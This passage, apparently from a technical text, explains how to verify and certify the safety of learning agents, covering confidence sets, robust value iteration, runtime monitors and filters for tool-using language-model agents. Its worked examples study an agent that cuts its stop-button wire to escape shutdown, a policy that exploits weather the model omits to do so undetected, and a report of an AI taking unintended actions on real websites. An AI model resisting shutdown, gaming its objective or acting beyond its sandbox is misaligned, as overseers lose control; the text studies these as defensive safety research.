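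A calculation shows how much such assumptions matter. Suppose two aircraft are at the same height, and one has to climb 100 feet to avoid a near collision. Its pilot accelerates upwards at 8 feet per second squared until the aircraft is climbing at 25 feet per second (1,500 feet per minute). The climb takes about 5.6 seconds if the pilot reacts at once and 10.6 seconds if the pilot takes 5 seconds to react. With 8 seconds left, the advice to climb is therefore safe in a model that omits the delay, but in a model that includes it, the aircraft has gained only 36 feet when the other one arrives.

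Checking the table against the model that produced it would mainly have tested the optimisation software. The advice was the best available in that model, so any error in the model's grid or probabilities would have affected both the advice and the check. Optimisation can also favour actions that look good only because of such errors. The second model made different simplifications, so it could expose some of these problems.

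Each conflict between the models gives engineers a specific situation to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the advice is wrong. ACAS X keeps updating its advice, so a later warning may still prevent a collision. Jeannin and colleagues extended their proof to cover such follow-up advice. The original objective also accepted some risk in exchange for fewer unnecessary alerts. For the delivery robot, a useful second model would divide each trip into short steps and let the stop request arrive at any step.

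### Policies with hidden information and memory

An agent that can't see the full state often does better if it remembers past observations. If its memory has finitely many settings, the verifier can still use the Markov chain algorithm. Each state of the chain combines a state of the model with a memory setting, so a model with 1,000 states and a policy with 16 memory settings give at most 16,000 combinations. The agent's choice depends only on its memory and the latest observation, but the chain's states also include the facts hidden from the agent.

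In the earlier example, the delivery robot's button is broken 5 per cent of the time and its sensor is wrong 10 per cent of the time. One "working" reading was not enough to keep the robot's chance of setting off with a broken button below 0.1 per cent. Suppose the robot instead takes two readings and sets off only if both are "working". If the sensor's errors are independent, it sets off with a broken button in 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.05 per cent of runs, which meets the limit.

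A small change to this policy removes the benefit of the sensor. If the robot keeps taking readings until it gets two "working" results in a row, it will eventually get them by chance even when the button is broken. It therefore sets off with a broken button in 5 per cent of runs, the same as if it had no sensor. A reviewer could easily confuse the two policies because both require two good readings, but the Markov chain gives a probability of 0.0005 for the original policy and 0.05 for the changed one.

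Memory in a neural network is much harder to enumerate. A recurrent network stores its history in a list of numbers that it updates after each observation. With two possible observations per step, there are about a million histories after 20 steps and a trillion after 40. A verifier can put bounds on the stored numbers instead, but these bounds may include values that no real history could produce, causing more false alarms. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes running the policy to sample histories that do occur, with statistical limits on the error. The method can handle larger networks, but its results are no longer certain. A language-model agent has the same problem on a larger scale, because its memory includes the whole text of its conversation.

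Proving something about every policy is far harder when the agent can't see the full state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that deciding whether any policy can reach a given score is PSPACE-hard, even over a limited number of steps. The problem is therefore at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method for all such problems. It is this hard because a policy can react differently to every possible history. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved that the problem is undecidable over an unlimited number of steps, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every model whether some policy reaches a goal with more than a given probability.

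These results concern the general problem, which a verifier can often avoid. One way is to compute the worst case for the ordinary Markov decision process, in which the agent sees everything. Extra information can only widen the agent's options, so the result is an upper bound for every policy that sees less. If that bound is within the limit, the proof is complete. The marking procedure also still works for checking whether a bad state is reachable at all, because an agent that acts at random could follow any path through the model, however little it sees.

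## Allowing for estimation error in the model

The delivery robot's transition table gives the probability of a stop request as exactly 0.2. In a real building, someone has to estimate this probability, q, from a limited number of trips, and a small error can reverse the verification result. An added penalty for cutting the wire works only if it exceeds 10q − 1, so a penalty of 1.5 is enough only when q is below 0.25.

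Suppose the verifier observes 100 trips and counts 20 stop requests. The estimate of q is 0.2, for which a penalty of 1.5 is more than enough. But if q were 0.25, the verifier would see 20 requests or fewer about 15 per cent of the time, so 100 trips are too few to establish that the penalty is large enough.

Hoeffding's inequality turns this doubt into a number. If n trips are independent and each brings a request with probability q, the chance that the observed share falls short of q by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this chance to 0.05 and solving for t gives

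t = √(ln 20 / (2n)).

The verifier adds t to the observed share to get a 95 per cent upper bound on q, and then works out the penalty for that bound.

| Stop requests | t | Upper bound on q | Penalty needed | Verdict on a penalty of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in 100 trips | 0.122 | 0.322 | 2.22 | no certificate |
| 200 in 1,000 trips | 0.039 | 0.239 | 1.39 | certificate |

The estimate is 0.2 in both cases, and only the amount of data differs. If a fifth of all trips bring a request, the verifier needs data from about 600 trips to push the bound below 0.25. The designer could instead raise the penalty to 2.5, for which the first 100 trips already provide enough data.

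The 95 per cent describes the procedure. If q is above 0.25, a verifier who follows these steps will issue a false certificate at most one time in twenty. The 95 per cent doesn't mean that q has a 95 per cent chance of being below 0.239, because q is fixed and only the data vary.

Even when the certificate still holds, estimation error removes most of its margin. At q = 0.239 the margin falls from 0.5 to 0.11, so a policy with a planning error of 0.05 could cut the wire on about 44 per cent of trips instead of 10 per cent.

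A claim about one trained network can be much less sensitive to error in q. A network that cuts its wire on 2 per cent of trips ignores a request with probability 0.02q. Even at q = 0.322, that probability is 0.0064, which is within the limit of 0.01. The 100 trips are therefore enough for this claim, although they were too few for the claim about the objective.

Hoeffding's inequality is simple, but the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the exact binomial distribution of the count, typically gives tighter intervals. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) uses it for this reason. For the robot, Clopper–Pearson gives upper bounds of about 0.277 and 0.222. The 100 trips are still not enough, because the penalty would have to be 1.77, but about 220 trips would be enough instead of 600.

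### Confidence sets

A confidence set contains every set of transition probabilities consistent with the data at the chosen confidence level. For the robot's q, it is the interval from 0 to 0.239. For a larger model, the verifier builds one such set for each row, which lists the next-state probabilities for one state and action. If the safety property holds for every model in the combined set, we can be 95 per cent confident that it holds for the true model.

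That confidence has to cover all the rows at once. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, describe the usual approach, which divides the allowed error equally among the transitions. With a thousand transitions and a total error of 5 per cent, each interval may fail with probability 0.00005. This changes ln 20 to ln 20,000 in Hoeffding's formula, which makes each interval only about 1.8 times as wide. The harder part is collecting enough samples for every row, because an agent visits some states rarely. Where nobody has tried an action, Schnitzer and colleagues use the interval from 0 to 1.

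### Robust value iteration

The next step is to find the worst result that any model in the confidence set can produce. The standard sources for this method are two 2005 papers, Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* and Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming*, which had circulated as a technical report since 2002. Both start from the observation that the best policy can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which people usually estimate from data and then treat as exact.

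Their method, robust value iteration, repeats the ordinary calculation with one change. At every step it uses the worst transition probabilities that the data allow. For the highest probability x(s) of reaching a bad state from s, the equation becomes

x(s) = max over a of max over P in C(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · x(s′),

where C(s, a) is the confidence set for that state and action. For a trained policy, the average over the policy's own actions replaces the first maximum.

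When the sets are intervals, Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give a short procedure for the inner maximum. Start every next state at its lower limit. Then hand out the remaining probability, filling the worst next state up to its upper limit first, then the second worst, until nothing is left. Suppose a robot may next be in "ignored", "cut" or "delivered", from which the chances of ending in "ignored" are 1, 0.2 and 0:

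| Next state | Interval | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|
| ignored | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.15 |
| cut | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.35 |
| delivered | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 |

The lower limits add up to 0.75, which leaves 0.25 to assign. In the worst case, 0.1 of it goes to "ignored" and the other 0.15 goes to "cut". The result is 0.15 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.22, compared with 0.16 at the midpoints of the intervals.

To prove something about an objective, a verifier has to adapt robust value iteration. The method normally looks for the policy with the best worst-case return, but an agent trained in a real building maximises its return under the true q, whatever that is. The verifier therefore computes the lowest possible return from going and the highest possible return from cutting. Suilen and colleagues describe the optimistic version of the algorithm, which computes the highest return. With 1,000 trips and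 a penalty of 1.5, going returns at least 7.61. Cutting returns exactly 7.5, because after a cut the robot earns 10 with or without a stop request.

#### When two rows share one unknown

Robust value iteration picks the worst probabilities for each row separately. This relies on an assumption Iyengar calls rectangularity, which is that the choice of probabilities for one state and action doesn't restrict the choice for any other, or for the same state and action later. *Robust dynamic programming* notes that the assumption isn't always appropriate, and it doesn't hold for the delivery robot. The same overseer makes the same requests whether or not the wire is intact, so the same q appears in the rows for going from "live" and going from "cut".

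This does no harm when the designer penalises cutting the wire. Suppose the designer penalises ignored requests instead, and 1,000 trips give a two-sided interval for q from 0.157 to 0.243. If q is the same in both rows, any penalty above 5.9 makes going the better choice. But robust value iteration can use 0.243 for a robot with a live button and 0.157 for one with a cut wire, which raises the required penalty to above 9.1. A penalty that large is safe, but the verifier would wrongly reject a penalty of 7.

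*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that the assumption can't simply be dropped, because step-by-step methods of this kind work only when the uncertainty is independent across states, or across states and actions. Without such independence, the problem is NP-hard in general. Schnitzer and colleagues recover some of the lost precision for models whose transition probabilities follow known formulas with unknown parameters. In their example, a Mars rover receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels, and the chance of a successful message at each position is a known mixture of the two reliabilities. They work out which pairs of reliabilities fit all the intervals at once, then enclose the result in simpler sets that robust value iteration can handle. Where two transitions have the same formula, as in the delivery robot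 example, they pool the counts.

The worst-case calculation also allows q to change each time the robot returns to a state, although the verifier estimated q by assuming it stays fixed. In their earlier conference paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui accept this because the problem with a fixed q seems hard to solve over a finite horizon. The result is still a valid bound, though it may be looser than necessary.

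They thought intervals could represent statistical uncertainty very poorly and lead to overcautious policies. They preferred sets containing every distribution under which the observed counts are reasonably likely, and showed that using these sets adds almost nothing to the computing time. Nevertheless, Suilen and colleagues found in 2024 that PRISM and Storm both supported basic interval models, while general-purpose tools for other kinds of robust model were scarce.

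### Checking the data more than once

A verifier who gets no certificate after 100 trips will naturally collect more and try again. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, point out that this invalidates the guarantee. A 95 per cent bound fails at most 5 per cent of the time if the sample size is chosen in advance, but recomputing it until it looks good enough gives it many chances to fail. They prove that, for some transition probabilities, the usual intervals are certain to exclude the true value at some point if recomputed for ever at a strict enough confidence level. Most published methods for learning a decision model from repeated sampling make this mistake, so their correctness proofs are invalid.

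The simplest repair is to divide the allowed error among the planned checks. If the verifier checks after every 100 trips up to 1,000, each of the ten checks is allowed an error probability of 0.005. With 200 requests in 1,000 trips, the upper bound on q is 0.2515, compared with 0.239 for a single check, and the penalty needed is just over 1.5. The data are therefore not enough for a certificate, although they would have been if the verifier had checked only once.

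Dividing the error treats each check as a separate experiment, although later checks reuse all the earlier data. A confidence sequence accounts for this overlap and gives bounds that hold at every sample size simultaneously, so the verifier can stop whenever the result is good enough. Kueffner and colleagues report that, on a set of standard benchmarks, their best method reduced the data needed by an average factor of 50 compared with the earlier method they considered sound.

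### A certificate from an agent's logs

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) combines confidence sets and robust value iteration into a complete certificate for software agents built on language models. These agents act by calling tools, and some calls, such as deleting a database, are irreversible. A filter between the agent and its tools allows only certain calls in each situation. The certificate bounds the probability that any agent restricted by the filter causes irreversible harm within T steps.

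#### States and assumptions

The natural state of a language-model agent is the whole transcript of its work, and there are endlessly many possible transcripts. Baheri and Wei replace the transcript with a few true-or-false statements that an engineer chooses, such as "the agent has permission to write" or "an irreversible call has happened". Each combination of truth values is one abstract state. The actions are types of tool call, plus a HALT action that hands control to a human.

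The proof rests on four assumptions:

1. Given the abstract state and the action, nothing else in the transcript affects the next abstract state.
2. Unsafe states are permanent.
3. Halting is always possible and always safe.
4. The tools respond in the same way whichever agent calls them.

The engineer must also list the possible next states for each row. Including extra states only loosens the result, but leaving out a possible one invalidates it.

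#### The radius

Baheri and Wei measure the error in a row by its L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities. For a row with k possible next states and n samples, an inequality due to Weissman and colleagues bounds the chance that this distance is η or more by (2ᵏ − 2) · exp(−nη²/2). Dividing a total error δ among R uncertain rows and solving for η gives the radius

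β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2ᵏ − 2) · R/δ ) ).

The confidence set for the row contains every distribution within β of the estimate.

The delivery robot has two uncertain rows, going from "live" and going from "cut", each with two possible next states. With 1,000 samples for each row and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln 80 and the radius is 0.094. The probability of a stop request can rise by at most half the radius, because raising one probability by 0.047 lowers the other by the same amount and the distance is the sum of both changes. The upper bound on q is therefore 0.247 and the penalty needed is 1.47. A penalty of 1.5 is still enough for the certificate, but with a margin of only 0.03. The bound is higher than Hoeffding's 0.239 because it covers both rows and errors in both directions.

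#### Fixing the sample budget in advance

Weissman's inequality applies to a sample size fixed in advance, but in an agent's logs the number of visits to a row depends on the outcomes of earlier visits. Suppose an agent repeats a tool call until it succeeds, and each attempt succeeds half the time. The log of a task always ends with a success, so the share of failures within a single task averages 31 per cent instead of 50. Pooling many tasks reduces this bias, but the inequality still doesn't apply.

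Baheri and Wei therefore fix the number of outcomes they will use for each row before anyone looks at the data. They use the first outcomes recorded, up to that number, and discard the rest. If a row has fewer outcomes than that, they discard its estimate and allow every distribution over its listed next states. For logs that somebody has already examined, they recommend a confidence sequence or a separate batch of data.

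The rule makes the filter more restrictive. In one test, the filter forbade 50.5 per cent of the available combinations of state and action, but it would have forbidden only 25.5 per cent if it could have used every sample.

A row without enough data can matter a lot or not at all. If nobody has ever let the delivery robot drive with a cut wire, there are no data on how often it would then ignore a request. The penalty calculation doesn't change, because the robot receives 10 either way. But if a network cuts its wire on 2 per cent of trips, in the worst case the robot ignores a request on every one of those trips, and the bound is 0.02, twice the limit.

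#### The theorem

Robust value iteration over T steps computes the certificate. It starts with a value of 1 for unsafe states and 0 for the others, and at each step takes the worst allowed action and the worst distribution in the confidence set. By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, no agent that respects the filter has a higher risk than the computed number, from any starting state and for any number of steps up to T.

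The proof first uses the radius to show that all the true rows lie in their confidence sets with probability at least 1 − δ. When they do, induction on the number of steps shows that the true worst case never exceeds the computed one. The first part doesn't depend on the filter, so an engineer can use the same logs to design the filter and to certify it. The proof also doesn't depend on the agent, so a company can replace its language model without redoing the certificate, as long as the tools, the permissions and the definition of harm stay the same.

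#### Growth with the horizon

The certificate can exceed the true worst-case risk by up to β more at each step, half because the estimate may be wrong and half because the worst case moves further away from the estimate. After T steps the gap may be as large as Tβ. With the robot's radius of β = 0.094, this bound exceeds 1 after 11 steps and no longer guarantees a useful certificate. Because β shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a horizon ten times as long requires a hundred times as much data for the same guarantee.

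Total rewards can be even more sensitive to estimation error. For one delivery, replacing q = 0.2 with its upper bound of 0.247 raises the required penalty by 0.47. For the robot with ten parcels, it raises the penalty from about 63 to about 70, an increase fifteen times as large. A higher q makes an early shutdown more likely, which prevents all the remaining deliveries.

The first assumption, that the rest of the transcript doesn't matter, rarely holds exactly. If the rest of the transcript changes the distribution of the next state by at most η in L1 distance, Baheri and Wei show that adding η to every radius restores the guarantee and raises the certificate by at most Tη/2. For η = 0.01 and T = 16 steps, the increase is at most 0.08.

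#### Experiments

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a grid of 49 cells with a known slipping probability, where they could compute the true risk exactly. They drew 100 independent sets of logs at each of two sizes, built a new filter from each set, and compared its certificate with the true risk. The true risk was within the certificate for all 100 sets at each size, which is consistent with the guaranteed 95 per cent. It was also within the chosen limit of 10 per cent every time.

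With 12,000 logged episodes, the certificates were conservative, averaging 0.074 compared with an average true worst-case risk of 0.008. With 2,500 episodes, the true risk was even lower, at 0.002, because greater uncertainty led the filter to block more actions.

The second test used a simulated file system and logs from a competent agent that had never done anything dangerous. Baheri and Wei compared their filter with one that treated the estimated probabilities as exact. The logs contained no harmful transitions, so the comparison filter gave them a probability of zero, forbade nothing and certified zero risk. An adversarial policy then caused harm every time, in all 200 repetitions. Baheri and Wei's filter also certified zero risk, by forbidding 4.2 per cent of state-action pairs, and the adversarial policy never caused harm. The competent agent succeeded 99 per cent of the time with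 either filter.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found a milder version of the same failure. In three simulated tasks, filters built from point estimates often missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. Filters built from confidence sets met it, although with very little data the sets were sometimes too wide for any filter to exist. They measured safety on only 15 test episodes at a time, so the theorem behind the confidence-set filters is stronger evidence than the measurements. Their method also needs a simulator that can sample any state and action on demand, while Baheri and Wei's method does not.

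#### Testing the state description

Everything in Baheri and Wei's certificate depends on the engineer's choice of facts, so they also test that choice. For each row with enough data, they check whether what happened next varied with the previous state. If the state description is adequate, the previous state should make no difference.

The test found no dependence in any of 160 rows on the grid or 15 rows in the file system. It can catch a real defect, since it rejected 4 of the 7 rows it could examine when the description was changed to omit whether the agent had received confirmation.

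The test can't certify a description, because it covers only the rows the agent visited and the kind of history the engineer thought to compare. Comparing previous actions as well as previous states divided the data into groups so small that no row on the grid had enough for a test. Suppose someone describes the delivery robot without recording whether its wire is cut. The test could reveal the mistake if the logs include some cuts, since trips after a cut never end in "off". If the robot never cut its wire during logging, the faulty description passes.

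An engineer who adds a fact to the description after a failed test is also using the data to choose the model, which the theorem doesn't allow for. Baheri and Wei advise using one set of logs to develop the description and a separate set for the certificate.

### Transitions nobody has seen

The verifier can represent an imprecisely estimated transition probability as a range and carry that range through the calculation. A transition that never occurred in the data is harder to handle, because it may be impossible or merely rare, and the model may wrongly omit it.

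Suppose the overseer has shut the robot down 1,000 times and it has never switched itself back on. The estimated probability of a restart is zero, so "off" is permanent in a model built from that estimate. But the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on this probability is about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, the robot would have a 95 per cent chance of restarting at least once in the next thousand shutdowns. The data are therefore much stronger evidence that the robot will stay off after the next shutdown than that it will stay off after every shutdown in its lifetime.

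Over an unlimited horizon, estimates from finite data support no claim at all. Kueffner and colleagues give the example of tossing a coin until it lands heads. If the chance of heads on each toss is above zero, the coin eventually lands heads with probability 1, and otherwise it never does. No finite run of tails can distinguish a zero chance from a very small one, so the probability of eventually getting heads could be 0 or 1.

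There are two common ways to allow for transitions that are missing from the data, and both require outside knowledge. The modeller can declare which transitions are possible, using a wiring diagram or a tool's documentation, and use the data only to estimate their probabilities. Or the modeller can assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use this assumption to detect when all the possible next states in a row have been observed. Once the lower limits on the probabilities of the observed next states add up to more than 1 minus the minimum, there cannot be another next state. With a minimum of 1 per cent, about 300 samples give a 95 per cent chance of seeing any particular next state. But no amount of data can confirm the minimum, and 1 per cent would be too high for rare hardware faults.

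The choice of algorithm also depends on whether any interval starts at zero. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) separates models in which every possible transition has a positive lower limit on its probability from models in which some lower limits are zero. Suppose a robot keeps trying to reach its charging dock, and each attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.001 and 0.1. The robot is certain to get there eventually. If the interval starts at 0 instead, in the worst case no attempt succeeds and the robot never arrives. The paper shows that ordinary methods for temporal logic carry over to models with positive lower limits, while models with zero lower limits require a more demanding analysis that treats the uncertainty as an opponent. A bound on the probability of reaching a bad state within a fixed number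 of steps avoids this difficulty, even when some lower limits are zero.

### Sampling the policy directly

A verifier can also skip the model, run the finished policy many times and count failures. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound on f of roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
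|---|---|
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Baheri and Wei ran seven agents behind their filter for 150 episodes each and saw no unsafe outcomes, which bounds each agent's rate at 2 per cent. Pooling all 1,050 episodes gives a bound of 0.29 per cent, but only on the seven agents' average rate. One agent could still have a rate close to 2 per cent if the other six never failed.

Sampling doesn't require a list of states or a Markov assumption, and the number of runs doesn't depend on how complicated the environment is. But the bound applies only to the policy tested, under the conditions of the test. Bounding the failure rate at 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 runs if none may fail, or about 4,700 if one may. The verifier has to choose between these plans before starting, because extending a 3,000-run test after seeing a failure makes an unsafe policy more likely to pass.

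The verifier also has to count the right events. To show that the delivery robot ignores fewer than 1 per cent of stop requests, the verifier needs to observe about 300 requests with none ignored. Only a fifth of the robot's trips bring a request, so 300 trips would include only about 60 requests, and the verifier needs about 1,500 trips.

A model can reduce the number of test runs needed to establish a bound. Suppose the robot completes 300 trips without cutting its wire, which bounds its rate of cutting at 1 per cent. Earlier logs bound q at 0.239, so in the model the robot ignores a request on at most 0.24 per cent of trips. Each bound holds with 95 per cent confidence, so both hold together with 90 per cent confidence. Without the model, the verifier would need about 970 trips with no ignored requests to reach the same figure at the same confidence. The verifier would also have to repeat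 all of those trips for every retrained network, whereas the bound on q carries over as long as the overseer behaves as before.

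## When the decision model leaves something out

Confidence sets protect a verifier against wrong numbers in a model that has the right variables, but a model can also lack a variable that matters. More data corrects wrong numbers without supplying the missing variable, and it can make a false certificate look better supported.

### A robot that sees the weather

Suppose the delivery robot makes one trip a day, and its overseer requests a stop on 10 per cent of dry days and 30 per cent of wet days. Wet and dry days are equally common. The decision model omits the weather and contains only the average probability of a stop request, 0.2. With an added penalty of 1.5, going returns 8 in the model and cutting the wire returns 7.5. The verifier therefore certifies that every optimal policy leaves the wire alone.

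The real robot has a camera and can see whether it is raining:

| Day | Chance of a stop request | Go | Cut the wire, then go |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry | 0.1 | 9 | 7.5 |
| wet | 0.3 | 7 | 7.5 |
| average day in the model | 0.2 | 8 | 7.5 |

The best policy for this robot is to cut the wire whenever it rains. The robot then ignores a stop request on 0.5 × 0.3 = 15 per cent of all days, which is fifteen times the limit. Requests come on 20 per cent of days, so the robot ignores three quarters of them.

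The theorem is still true, and it would protect the overseer of a robot that couldn't see the weather. It doesn't protect the overseer here because the robot can act on information that the model doesn't contain. No policy in the model can depend on the weather, so the proof never compared the policy that the robot learned with the option of going.

A million trips would lower the 95 per cent upper bound on the average to about 0.201. The verifier could then justify an added penalty of only 1.02, and the robot would gain even more by cutting on wet days. If each day's weather is independent of other days', the record of stop requests looks exactly like one produced by a fixed 0.2 chance, so testing the Markov assumption on that record would not reveal a problem.

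The robot's average score is (9 + 7.5)/2 = 8.25, but no policy in the model can earn more than 8. A return that stays above the model's maximum shows that the model is wrong. Developers may miss this because they are usually pleased when an agent does better than expected.

Adding the weather to the state fixes the problem, but the modeller has to think of it first. A larger penalty gives some protection even if they don't. An added penalty of 2.5 is enough if the chance of a stop request stays below 0.35 in every circumstance the robot can recognise. The verifier doesn't have to list those circumstances, but does need a reason to believe the bound holds. Even a penalty that is large enough whatever the chance of a request doesn't protect against a route left out of the model, such as the detour without radio reception.

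A decision model can also have the wrong boundary for the environment. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, so it was wrong to assume that the agent's actions stayed inside the test environment.

### Checking the model while the agent runs

Engineers can test some of the model's assumptions during operation. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for doing this in physical systems, whose models always differ somewhat from reality. A theorem prover derives simple arithmetic checks from the verified model and proves that whenever the checks hold, the safety proof applies to what the system is doing.

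Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. Suppose it holds 100 litres and now contains 99.5. A controller sets the flow at least once a second, to at most 1 litre per second in or out. The tank is safe in the model if the inflow is never more than the remaining space divided by the time until the next decision, which here allows 0.5 litres per second. Mitsch and Platzer derive three monitors:

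| Monitor | What it checks | In the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | whether the model allows the chosen action | rejects an inflow of 0.8 |
| Model monitor | whether the model can explain the change since the last reading | compares the new level with the old level plus flow times time |
| Prediction monitor | whether a deviation of limited size could make the next state unsafe | rejects an inflow above 0.4 if the true flow can be off by 0.1 |

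When a check fails, a verified fail-safe action replaces the controller's choice.

The model monitor can detect a problem too late. Suppose the controller chooses an inflow of 0.5, but a faulty valve lets in 0.7. A second later the level should be 100 litres, but the sensor reads 100.2. The monitor detects the mismatch after the tank has already overflowed. The prediction monitor could have prevented this only if the engineers had allowed for a flow error of at least 0.2. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no safety guarantee is possible if the real system can deviate from the model without limit. The size of the allowed deviation is therefore another assumption about what the engineers didn't model. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) applies such monitors to systems with hidden state, where recovery also depends on a fallback that intervenes as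 soon as the violation starts.

For the delivery robot, a controller monitor that blocks wire cutting would solve the weather problem immediately. It would also make the penalty unnecessary, but it only works where someone can block the action. A model monitor that only checks whether each event is possible would never detect the missing weather, because stop requests and quiet days are both possible in the model. Detecting it takes statistics, and somebody would have to think of counting wet days separately. If requests come on 30 per cent of wet days, Hoeffding's inequality needs about 150 wet days to rule out the model's 20 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. By then, the robot has ignored about 45 requests.

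#### Learning behind a monitor

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer use these monitors to restrict an agent while it learns by trial and error. As long as the model monitor finds no mismatch, the agent may choose only actions that the controller monitor allows. They prove that this restriction keeps the agent safe throughout training if the model is accurate.

Fulton and Platzer tested this on a simulated car that follows another car. After 100,000 training steps, the ordinary agent crashed from 10,492 of 12,848 starting positions, and the monitored agent crashed from none. However, the monitored agent wasn't very useful, because it lost the car in front from 96 per cent of the starting positions. They then added a disturbance that the model didn't include, a sudden change in the distance between the cars with a probability of 5 per cent. The monitored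 agent crashed from 5 positions, compared with 10,561 for the ordinary one. In a further test with the disturbance at 50 per cent, the monitored agent crashed from 41.

After a mismatch, their agent may take any action, because a wrong model no longer shows which actions are safe. This would be a bad rule for the delivery robot, since it would permit cutting the wire as soon as anything unexpected happened. Stopping is better wherever it is safe. In a variant of the experiment, rewarding the agent for returning to conditions that the model covers reduced the number of crashes from 41 to 34.

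*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) replaces the single model with a set of candidates, each with its own safety proof. The agent may take only actions that are safe according to every remaining candidate. After each step, the algorithm discards any candidate inconsistent with what happened, which gradually allows the agent more actions. A second version of the algorithm favours actions that will help rule out candidates. In the car simulation, with an unknown error in the acceleration, the method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 for Fulton and Platzer's earlier method.

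The safety theorem assumes that one of the candidate models is accurate. For the delivery robot, including a weather-dependent model in the set would prevent the false certificate, but a hundred models without weather would not, however much they differed in other ways.

#### Harm that comes too quickly

A run-time check can prevent harm only if it detects the mismatch and stops the agent before the harm is done. A system that takes up to 35 seconds to halt an agent, as OpenAI's does, can interrupt a slow mistake but not a command that deletes a database in one second. Irreversible actions therefore have to be checked before they run, as in Baheri and Wei's filter for tool calls. The filter can't observe the outcome at that point, so it relies on the model's prediction. As a result, run-time checks protect least against a wrong model when mistakes are irreversible.

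### Learned world models

Instead of writing a decision model by hand, developers can train a network, called a world model, to predict the results of an agent's actions. A world model can include details that no engineer would have listed, but it may leave out others, depending on what its training rewards.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that a model can contain enough information for a task but lack information needed for safety. Two histories may lead to the same reward but differ in a fact that determines which action is safe. Some learned models, such as the one in the game-playing system MuZero, predict rewards and good moves without reproducing what the agent observes. A model of this kind might merge the delivery robot's "delivered" and "ignored" states, which have the same reward.

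*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes methods that bound how far a learned model's transition probabilities and rewards differ from those of the real environment. A model checker can then analyse the learned model, and the verifier adds this error to the result. According to Delgrange, current estimates of the error are conservative and often assume that the data keep coming from the same distribution or that the agent has already explored every state.

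That assumption fails when the agent changes its behaviour. In Delgrange's example, a delivery agent trains mostly in the main corridor of a warehouse, then finds that a rarely used shortcut could earn it a high reward. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the training data didn't include the forklifts that drive there. Suppose the agent took the shortcut on 1 per cent of its training trips, and the model underestimates the chance of a collision there by 0.3. The error averaged over all training trips is only 0.003, but it rises to 0.3 if the agent starts taking the shortcut on every trip.

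The error must also be measured separately for cases that differ in the omitted variable. Checking the delivery robot's model against all days together gives a measured error of zero, because the predicted and observed request rates are both 0.2. Checking wet and dry days separately gives an error of 0.1 on each. A small measured error therefore doesn't show that the model includes every relevant variable.

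Delgrange proposes updating the error estimates as the agent explores and treating routes with too little data as uncertified. The agent would adopt a new policy only if it improved on the current one under every model that fits the data. This would keep the warehouse agent out of the shortcut until someone had collected data there. It would not help with the weather, because those models might all leave it out. The paper is a research agenda, and Delgrange says existing methods for certifying policy updates need a lot of data and don't scale to general environments.

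### Agents that change or create agents

If an agent can rewrite its own program or start a new one, the modeller can't list every program that might result. An ideal verifier would take any program and determine whether it could ever misbehave. Nayebi proves that no such procedure exists:

1. Suppose a procedure V always determines correctly, for any agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever misbehaving.
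2. Take an arbitrary program P, and build an agent that runs P step by step and otherwise does nothing. If P finishes, the agent misbehaves.
3. This agent can misbehave only if P eventually finishes, so V's answer also determines whether P finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program. V therefore can't exist.

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, had reached the same conclusion by a different proof, which covers any standard of behaviour that forbids something but always leaves the agent at least one permitted action. Nayebi adds that the problem remains even if the verifier can consult the records of an oversight protocol, such as a debate between AI systems, as long as the agents can consult those records too.

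The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every agent, but it doesn't prevent anyone from proving a particular agent safe. Jilk gives the trivial example of an agent that never acts. A developer can also refuse to run any new agent that lacks a safety proof. Some safe agents would never run because nobody could find a proof for them, but no unsafe agent would run as long as the model was accurate.

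The theorem doesn't apply to finite models because it depends on programs with unlimited memory, which can keep reaching new states forever. A finite model has a limited number of states, so the marking procedure always finishes. Real computers are also finite, so in principle the theorem doesn't apply to them either. This doesn't help much in practice, because even 300 bits of memory have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible settings, far too many for any computer to go through.

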